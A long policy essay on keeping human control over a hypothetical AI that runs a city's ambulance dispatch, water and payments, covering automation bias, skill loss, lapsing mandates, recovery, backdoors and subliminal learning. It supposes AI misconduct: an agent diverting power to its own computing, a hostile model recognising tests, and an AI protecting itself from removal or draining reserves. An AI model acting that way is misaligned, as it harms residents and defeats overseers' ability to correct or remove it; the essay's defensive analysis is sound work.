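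Fear of punishment does not explain why pilots land from unstable approaches. In a survey of 2,340 pilots, nearly half said their company reprimanded pilots for unstable approaches, while 3% to 7% said it did so for go-arounds. Perception of risk mattered much more. Pilots who recalled landing from an unstable approach rated its risk at about 2.4 out of 6, while those who recalled going around rated theirs above 4. Only 13% of those who landed remembered anyone in the cockpit prompting a go-around, compared with 56% of those who went around. Memory may exaggerate these differences, because a safe landing makes the approach seem less dangerous afterwards.

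The pilots also had some reason not to go around. Many considered the criteria unrealistic, and crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. But a couple of airlines said their compliance was close to 100%, so the industry's rate is not inevitable. Blajev and Curtis recommend more realistic criteria, automatic warnings, compliance targets, and a follow-up without punishment whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach.

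The city's keyholders could easily fall into the same habit. If only 15% of single alarms are correct, the first three will all be false about 61% of the time. Keyholders who ignore them will see nothing bad happen, and may ignore the fourth too. The council should therefore require keyholders to vote on every alarm and give reasons when they decide not to suspend the AI.

### Deference, boredom and lost skill

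People who supervise software tend to accept its advice with too little checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by giving radiologists suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

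Teaching people about AI does not seem to fix this. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those whose advice had errors planted in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received the original advice. In both experiments, part of the gap comes from losing good advice and the rest from following bad advice.

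Adding a person can make a good system worse. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The council would appoint an AI dispatcher because it was better than people, so adding human supervisors would fall into the second case. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that having a person in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may reduce accuracy.

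A very reliable AI is also tedious to watch. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) reports that people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports counter this by projecting fake weapons onto baggage scans. The city could similarly plant wrong dispatch suggestions in a supervisor's queue, as long as the software blocked them from reaching an ambulance.

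Skills also fade, some faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand mostly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, a former pump operator may remember how to close a valve but not which one to close first.

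Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of skill loss among Polish doctors who had begun using AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth in 22% of the examinations they did without AI, compared with 28% before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

### Oversight on paper

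Governments often respond to the risks of their algorithms by requiring human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, which an agency can get around by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful" without precisely defining the term.

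Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the software recommends releasing. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

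Green argues that policies requiring human oversight also lend legitimacy to bad systems, because an agency can advertise the software's accuracy and answer critics by pointing to the human overseer. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers, but also defended it as only a "second opinion". Green would instead require an agency to justify the software in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

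Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of their algorithm's errors, and people do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's. Green studied only people who judge individual decisions as the software produces them. Keyholders who compare a year of hospital records are doing something closer to the institutional oversight he recommends. His findings are therefore a stronger argument against relying on overrides than against a power of removal. They also mean that a council should not accept a weak power of removal just because someone is watching each dispatch.

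Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that people in this position often fail, but put much of the blame on lawmakers who don't specify the person's role. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who rely on such lists expect a human and a machine together to have the strengths of both, but the pair can just as easily combine human slowness with machine inflexibility. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for the human and want the law to specify the role first, then regulate the whole system around it.

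In the city, a supervisor who corrects dispatches needs information that the AI lacks, such as a call from the ambulance crew. A supervisor who must take over in an emergency needs regular practice. The finance committee mainly adds friction by reviewing transfers, so it needs enough time to review them. If the city gives one tired employee all three jobs, that person will probably do none of them well.

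### Blame without control

Some overseers mainly absorb blame for a system they don't really control. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge". After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. Green points out that the chief himself had said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a more mixed case. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and could have braked, so she deserved some of the blame. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and federal investigators criticised its safety culture. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. In the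 city, the people outside the loop would include the supplier and perhaps the officials who cut the number of supervisors.

Blame also affects whether anyone orders a stop. Suppose a keyholder expects blame *B* for suspending a sound AI and *L* for leaving a failed one in office. A keyholder who cares only about avoiding blame would suspend the AI only when the chance that it has failed exceeds *B*/(*B* + *L*). If people blame a needless suspension five times as heavily as a missed failure, that chance has to exceed 83%. In the fifty-year example, suspension is right for the city once the chance of failure exceeds 7.7%, but this keyholder would act at that point only if *L* were at least twelve times *B*.

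The council can't control public anger that precisely, but it can reduce *B* by protecting anyone who votes for a suspension in good faith. It can raise *L* by reviewing decisions not to suspend as carefully as it reviews suspensions. Without such reviews, this protection would make it too easy to stop a sound AI.

### When removal costs too much to order

Even a brave keyholder should hesitate to suspend the AI if nobody can do its work. The fifty-year example values human rule at 1 a year. Each one-point drop in that value raises the chance of failure needed to justify a year's suspension by about 15 percentage points.

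Suppose the value of human rule falls by 0.3 a year as dispatchers retire and pump operators forget their work. In less than two years, a single alarm no longer justifies suspending the AI. After about fifteen years, even two independent alarms, which together imply a 77% chance of failure, don't justify it. This happens although the ordinance still gives the keyholders the same power and the cut-offs may work perfectly.

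Looking only one year ahead makes this trap worse. Suppose a return to human rule would bring two years of chaos, each worth −2, before staff relearned their jobs and the yearly value returned to 1. Justifying the switch would then take at least a 54% chance of failure over one year, but only about 17% over ten, because a failed AI would go on doing harm long after the staff had recovered. A council facing an election next spring may put too much weight on the first two years.

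### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends this worry from one city to whole societies. It argues that even incremental AI development could lead to an existential catastrophe, without any AI being openly hostile. Each replacement of people by AI may make sense for whoever makes it, since a city that keeps its pump operators pays more than a neighbour that lets them go. But each one also reduces the influence people would need to reverse the process. An AI might encourage this passivity deliberately, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

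One objection is that people would notice the decline and use their votes, their property and their own AI advisers to protect themselves. Societies have often limited competition that harmed everyone, for example by banning child labour. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But noticing it is not enough if each city loses money by acting alone, and AI advisers are less useful to people who have stopped checking advice.

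When machines replaced most farm labour in rich countries, the workers moved to factories and offices, where employers and states still needed them. Ordinary people gained political rights over the same period, which also seems to count against the argument. But this history is reassuring only if AI leaves people comparably important work, and nobody knows whether it will.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios and finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. But a city can buy a better AI and still keep enough dispatchers to do without it, so technological progress does not by itself determine who governs. It is harder to predict whether cities will keep paying for those dispatchers.

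The forecast of an existential catastrophe is therefore speculative, but ordinary retirements and budget cuts alone can leave the city unable to remove its AI.

### What practice and protection cost

The most direct remedy is a drill in which people take over the real work. A sound AI is worth 0.5 a year more than human rule, so running everything by hand for one day a month would lose about 0.016 a year, not counting wages. Suppose 2% of years end in a removal, followed by a year of human rule worth 1 with practised staff and −2 without them. Practice is then worth about 0.06 a year. If practice also stops the council from delaying each removal by a year for fear of chaos, it is worth another 0.12 a year.

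Some drills should be held at night and at short notice, because a drill on a quiet day with the best dispatchers shows little about how the staff would manage in harder conditions. Drills can also be dangerous. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent the public a missile warning, which the agency took 38 minutes to correct. The city should clearly label its exercises and keep the AI ready to take back a function if the staff can't cope.

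The city could also have people run one of its ten districts permanently. This would cost about 0.05 a year before wages, three times as much as the monthly drills, but it would give people continuous practice. Auditors could also compare that district with the ones the AI runs. If ambulances slow down in the AI's districts but not in the human one, traffic and weather are less likely to be the cause.

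Residents of that district could reasonably complain about getting worse service. Moving the human-run district every two months would spread the burden across the city. If the city kept 60 dispatchers and the district needed six, each could serve one two-month turn every twenty months and practise in the monthly drills between turns.

Protecting people who stop the system costs less. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. The city could similarly let any ambulance crew recommend suspending the AI from dispatch, and let the shift supervisor take over a district until the keyholders meet. The airline survey suggests that protection is not enough by itself, since pilots still landed even though few of them feared a reprimand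 for going around.

| Remedy | What it preserves | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly handover drills | Skill, and confidence that people can cope | Wages and a day of slower service | Staff rehearse only easy days |
| A human-run district | Daily practice, and a standard of comparison | Wages and slower service in one district | The council closes it to save money |
| Protection for those who stop the AI | Willingness to act | More needless stops | People still see no danger |
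| A mandate that lapses | A regular decision about whether to keep the AI | Audits, debate and some needless lapses | Renewal becomes routine |

### A mandate that lapses

The other three remedies still require someone to propose removing the AI. If its mandate instead expires every two years, the AI is removed unless the council votes to keep it. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the American government had used to collect telephone records in bulk, lapsed this way in March 2020 because the two houses of Congress did not agree on a renewal.

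But renewal can also become a habit. Under a 1976 law, American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. The law also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress did not do so for most of that time.

The city's mandate could decay in the same way. At the first renewal, councillors remember life before the AI and question the auditors closely. By the third, the AI has done well, the hearing is short, and someone suggests saving money on the next handover drill. By the fifth, the renewal is one line in the annual budget, so a councillor can oppose it only by voting against the whole budget.

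| | First renewal | Fifth renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Council debate | Two days | Six minutes |
| Votes against | 6 of 15 | None |
| Source of the performance report | Outside auditors | The AI and its supplier |
| Last full handover | Three months earlier | Four years earlier |
| Dispatchers who could work a shift tomorrow | 50 | 9 |
| Planted errors that supervisors caught | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

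A short debate and a unanimous vote may only mean that the AI governs well. A low rate of overrides could also come from a good AI, or from an inattentive supervisor. The last two rows are better evidence because they measure what people can do. A fall from 18 planted errors caught to 9 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

With nine dispatchers left, the city cannot safely let the AI's mandate lapse, so it can no longer rely on expiry to remove the AI. Councillors will vote for an emergency extension, and a minority that can delay the vote may demand favours for letting it proceed. To prevent this, the ordinance could allow renewal only if staff have completed a full handover within the past six months. It could also require a separate simple-majority vote on each function, with the mandates for dispatch, water and money expiring in different months so that the city never has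 to take back everything at once.

The ordinance could also require a break every four years, when people would run each function for a month, even if the council had already renewed the mandate. This would cost about 0.01 a year, less than the monthly drills, and would test the staff for longer. If the council keeps postponing the break because the city couldn't manage a month without the AI, it should start training people before it renews the mandate again.

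## Governing after removal, and repairing or replacing the AI

Dispatchers and pump operators who have kept in practice can take over on the day the keyholders remove the AI, but they will have to deal with what it has already done, including its payments, its orders, any records it has altered and any reservoirs it has drained.

In an extreme example from Perez, a misaligned agent that allocates a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing. This shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Officials halt the agent, but the plants need days to return to capacity, and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

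### When five of six plants stopped

Something similar happened in Israel in 2026, though no AI was involved. From 29 August, microscopic algae shut down five of the six large desalination plants on the Mediterranean coast. Desalination supplies nearly 80% of the country's domestic and municipal water, according to Globes' *Desalination plant shutdown exposes precarious reserves* (2026). *Desalination crisis explained* (Curiel, 2026) put the potential shortfall at 85,000 cubic metres an hour, about half of what Israel uses on a typical summer day.

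Israelis had another water supply from the national company, Mekorot, which drew on wells and the Sea of Galilee. It reached about 90% of its summer capacity, while farmers took large cuts. Mekorot had also run a drill for a cyberattack that would disable five of the six plants.

Most of the plants restarted on Monday night and shut down again on Tuesday morning, according to Xinhua's *Most Israeli desalination plants shut down due to turbid seawater* (2026). By Wednesday three were partly working and two were still offline, according to Turgeman's *‘Once-in-30-years phenomenon’* (2026). Globes later wrote that supply had returned to normal after the first day and that no taps ran dry. That is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's fourth-day report that several Jerusalem neighbourhoods had gone without water for long periods.

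The wells were also low before the algae arrived. Groundwater was about 1.9 metres above the "red line", the level below which the water's chemistry may change, compared with 5.3 metres in 2024. A second shutdown next summer could be worse than the first. A city that used its reserve to get through one removal should refill it before appointing another AI.

### How much water to store

Suppose that when people take over the city's pumps, they can supply 60% of the normal amount on the first day and 10 percentage points more each day after that. The city is short by 40% of a day's supply on day one, then 30%, 20% and 10%, and reaches full supply on day five. These shortfalls add up to one normal day's supply, so the city needs that much water in reserve. If each of its half a million residents uses 200 litres a day, the reserve must hold 100,000 cubic metres.

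More generally, if supply starts at a share *s* of normal and rises by *g* a day, the reserve in days of normal supply is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *s* + *g*) / (2*g*),

as long as the gap closes in a whole number of days. The table also covers four worse recoveries, one of them with a relapse like Israel's.

| How supply recovers | Reserve at normal use | Reserve if residents use 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on day one, then 10 points more each day | 1.0 days | 0.3 days |
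| 60% on day one, then 5 points more each day | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| 40% on day one, then 10 points more each day | 2.1 days | 1.0 days |
| 60%, 70%, back to 60% on day three, then 10 points more each day | 1.7 days | 0.6 days |
| Nothing for two days, then as in the first row | 3.0 days | 1.9 days |

Saving water is the cheapest measure here, but the city has to be able to ask residents for it without using the AI. The city should also plan for a reserve of more than one day, because the first row covers only the case where nothing goes wrong.

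The AI must not be able to use up the reserve before its removal. Engineers can place the outlet that the AI controls partway up each tank, so that the AI cannot drain the water below that level, and fit a hand-operated valve at the bottom for the caretakers.

The city can't stockpile ambulance dispatch, so it keeps trained people in reserve and has an agreement that neighbouring cities will answer some of its calls.

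### How long public services have worked by hand

Public computer systems have sometimes taken months to restore, while water can come back within days. On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's health service, the HSE, with ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for unlocking them. According to The Stack, the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services such as surgery and radiotherapy. The Journal reported that staff went back to paper records, and SC Media reported that recovery took more than four months. A review by the consultancy PwC found that the HSE had no documented plan for recovering most of its systems from an attack on this scale.

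The state's auditor put the cost at almost €100 million by 2022, and consultants estimated that the service would need another €657 million for security over seven years (The Irish Times (2022)). HSE (2025) reported that it had invested €102 million in cybersecurity in response. These figures do not include the effects of cancelled treatment on patients.

A battery fire in a state data centre in Daejeon disabled 709 South Korean government systems on 26 September 2025. Restoring them all took 95 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Bereaved families had trouble booking cremations, and officials permanently lost a shared drive that had no backup.

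A backup centre had stood unused since May 2023 for lack of money (Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The government budgeted 25.1 billion won for the centre's equipment in 2024 but did not spend it. After the fire, parliament approved 392 billion won for recovery systems and related work, including some for moving the old data centre.

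A quick recovery requires both copies of the data and standby servers to run them on. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reported that the burnt centre's server recovery rate, which measures how many servers had a standby ready to take over, was only 4.3%.

Other places had prepared better. In February 2024, ransomware hit more than a hundred Romanian health facilities, but recent backups limited the damage, according to BBC News' *Ransomware attack hits dozens of Romanian hospitals*. The authorities cut hospitals off from the internet to stop the attack from spreading, and staff worked on paper (Business Today (2026)). Saint Paul, Minnesota, also credited regular backups when it refused to pay a ransom in 2025 (City of Saint Paul (2025)). CBS News reported that the city planned to restore public safety and payroll first and expected everything else to take a few weeks.

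The closest precedent for the city's ambulances is Dallas, where the fire and rescue service dispatched crews by hand and by radio after a ransomware attack in May 2023, according to Dallas Observer. Topping (2026), in *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline*, reported that Lancaster was still recovering three weeks after it disconnected its computers on 6 August, but that the attack had not directly affected emergency calls or water. The city would get some of the same protection by keeping its three functions on separate systems.

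Removing an AI governor would probably be harder than these cases suggest. In most of them, the computers helped staff who still did the job themselves and so knew what to write on the paper forms.

### Who governs in the meantime

A city may need months to recover, so it also needs caretakers with the legal authority to run it in the meantime. The ordinance that appoints the AI should name them, because otherwise the choice might fall to the mayor, who may be a suspect. The obvious candidates are the heads of the human departments, each with a named deputy.

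After the June 2010 election, a caretaker government ran Belgium for the 541 days its parties took to form a new one. Convention limited the outgoing ministers to current business, but the limits were flexible enough that, with parliament's support, the ministers sent fighter jets to Libya. Belgium can finance such periods by releasing roughly a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

The city's caretakers could spend money at the rate of the last approved budget, hire temporary staff and ask neighbouring cities for help. They should not sell property, sign long contracts or appoint another AI. A six-month term would have been long enough for the recoveries in Ireland and South Korea, and the council could extend it by a public vote.

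Perez wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while an AI system is down. He finds no such requirement in existing continuity rules or AI law. He would set the minimum separately for each sector. The city's minimum might be to answer every emergency call and supply 50 litres of safe water per person a day. He also argues that the authority that orders a stop needs its own plan for working without the systems it stops.

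People should write the manual procedures and keep them on paper at each pumping station. If a hostile AI wrote them, it could put a mistake into the instructions for replacing it.

The caretakers also need records they can trust. Perez recommends keeping offline copies and regularly testing that staff can restore them. He would also let individuals keep their own copies of important medical and financial records where no agent can reach them. The city could log every payment, valve movement and dispatch on a separate machine, with each entry containing a cryptographic hash of the one before. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The entries have to come directly from the bank, the pumps and the vehicles, because the hashes can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

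### A different remedy for each failure

While the caretakers govern, investigators look for the cause, which determines whether the AI can come back.

| Failure | What happens to the AI | What else the city checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Engineers repair it and test the repair | Where the same mistake could occur again, and why earlier tests missed it |
| Subversion | The city rebuilds it from a clean copy, with new keys and passwords | How the intruder got in, and whether he still has access |
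| Hostile aims | The city retires the model for good | Everything the model wrote, configured or trained |

If the AI sent ambulances over a closed bridge, someone has to delete the bridge from the map, and the road department has to start reporting closures to whoever maintains the map. Otherwise the same thing will happen when another bridge closes.

After subversion, staff should create new passwords and keys on machines that have never been connected to the old system, and start using them only when they have closed the intruder's way in. If they type a new password into a computer that the intruder still controls, the intruder will have that too. A bribed contractor may have left a second way in, so investigators should keep searching after they find the first.

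A removed AI calls for the most suspicion if it had hostile aims, because a capable model can affect systems that stay in use after it is gone. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described one way this could happen in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into the code a machine runs. The compiler secretly adds a back door whenever it translates the login program, and it copies the instructions for doing this into each new version of itself that it translates. The back door then survives even if the compiler's written code is clean. An AI that maintains the city's software tools could hide a back door in the same way.

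A model can also pick up a trait from training data that another model generated. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they trained a second model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not come from the same original model. The city should therefore avoid a successor trained on the retired model's output, particularly one from the same family.

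Replacing everything the AI wrote could take years. The caretakers can start with the pump controls, the payment system and the monitoring, because that software could kill someone or hide a theft. They can have people and a model from another supplier review the rest. Investigators will also want a copy of the retired model. The city can encrypt the copy, store it offline and divide the key among several keyholders.

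If investigators can't rule out hostile aims, the city should apply the remedy for hostility, even though it may lose a good AI.

### Why an older version may have the same fault

The usual first response to a software failure is to restore an earlier version, which works if an update caused the failure. Restoring an earlier version would make the bridge problem worse, because its map would be even more out of date. It may also lack recent security fixes.

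If an AI has been subverted, the copy used to restore it must be older than the tampering, which may have happened long before the first symptom. In Nevada, a state employee downloaded a fake administration tool on 14 May 2025, which gave an attacker a hidden way in, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The state noticed the attack in late August. Even a complete backup from July might have contained the back door, and if the state had kept backups for only 90 days, none would have been older than the intrusion. The city should therefore keep at least one sealed copy from each year, along with its hash.

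A hostile aim that arose in training is present in every copy made since, including the one the council first approved. An earlier version may have behaved well only because it had less power or was less able to act on the same aim.

### Conditions for putting the AI back

None of the laws Perez surveyed specifies who may allow a stopped system to return, or on what evidence. He recommends that each order to stop a system state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that they are met. The American government let Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return in stages, but no statute required it to.

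Aviation has a stricter model. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for twenty months, until November 2020. The regulator had previously left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Before letting the aircraft return, it required new flight-control software and new pilot training, and it inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of leaving this to Boeing.

The city should first require an independent finding of what caused the problem. Replaying the emergency calls with and without the closed bridge would produce one. The problem's not coming back does not establish its cause, especially while the AI is switched off.

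The repaired system then has to pass tests that the old one would have failed. Testers can check this by running the old version too, since if it passes, the tests can't detect the fault. The tests also need enough cases. If a fault affects one call in 50, a test of 100 calls will miss it about 13% of the time, and a test of 150 calls less than 5% of the time. Passing these tests is good evidence that a coding error has been fixed, but poor evidence about a hostile model, because it may recognise the tests. This is another reason to retire such a model.

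The AI should get its powers back gradually. For the first month it could suggest dispatches while people make the decisions. It could then run dispatch in one district, and later across the whole city. Control of water and money could be returned separately after that. Each stage has to be long enough to reveal a failure. Three months without a failure rules out, at 95% confidence, only average rates above about one a month, so a short trial can detect only frequent faults.

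The supplier should not decide whether the AI returns, because it earns money if the AI does. It has to explain the system and carry out the repair, but the investigators should report to the keyholders. If the keyholders removed the AI permanently, reinstating it should take the same seven votes as appointing a new one.

### Reviewing what the AI decided

The city cannot cancel everything a failed AI did, because thousands of people have relied on its decisions. A contractor who repaired a road in good faith should keep the payment. Common-law courts apply a similar rule to human officials, often treating their acts as valid towards the public even if their appointment later proves defective. The ordinance could apply this rule to decisions the AI made before the removal order, except those that benefited an intruder or protected the AI from removal.

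People harmed by a decision need a way to have it changed. Perez notes that the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, and that from January 2027 Colorado will let consumers request human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". In both cases, the person affected has to ask. After removing an AI, the city knows more about the fault than any resident does, so it should find the affected decisions itself, which the Australian government did not do under Robodebt.

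Britain eventually had to overturn convictions in bulk because of Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. Courts had convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon. Appeals went slowly, so in May 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute. Those it cleared could take £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. The statute probably cleared some guilty people too, but waiting for each appeal would have left many innocent people convicted until they died.

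Compensation is harder when nobody can tell who was harmed. Suppose 1,380 ambulances arrive late in the eastern district in a year under a subverted AI, when 1,200 would have been normal. The AI caused 180 of those delays, or 13%. If every patient has to prove that the AI probably caused their delay, they may all lose, because the chance for each is only 13%. The city could instead pay each patient 13% of the harm the delay did. The total would be about right, but the 180 real victims would get far too little. Replaying the calls on a clean copy of the system can help by showing which patients had a closer ambulance free, and those patients should get full compensation.

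The city should pay first and then try to recover the money from the supplier or the intruder, since a lawsuit could take years. It can insure against part of the cost. Insurance paid $1.3 million after the Nevada attack. Cameron Call, a security executive quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal, doubted that the state's total cost figure included the economic cost of the outage.

### If the removal was a mistake

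An inquiry may find that nothing was wrong with the AI. In that case, the residents will have had slower ambulances for no reason, and the supplier will have lost its fees. Perez points out that existing laws do not specify who is liable for a wrongful stop.

The contract can set a fixed payment to the supplier for each month of a mistaken suspension. It should exclude claims for lost profits and damage to the supplier's reputation, because a threat of unlimited damages would make keyholders reluctant to act. Residents seriously harmed during the changeover should have the same access to compensation as those harmed by the AI. If somebody forged the evidence, the city should prosecute them and cancel any appointment they obtained through the forgery.

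Residents are also worse off while a sound AI governor stays suspended. If the removal was a false alarm, the AI can return without going through the full series of trial stages once engineers confirm that its hash matches the one stored before the removal. They need to check because somebody may have arranged the false alarm to get access to the AI while it was switched off.
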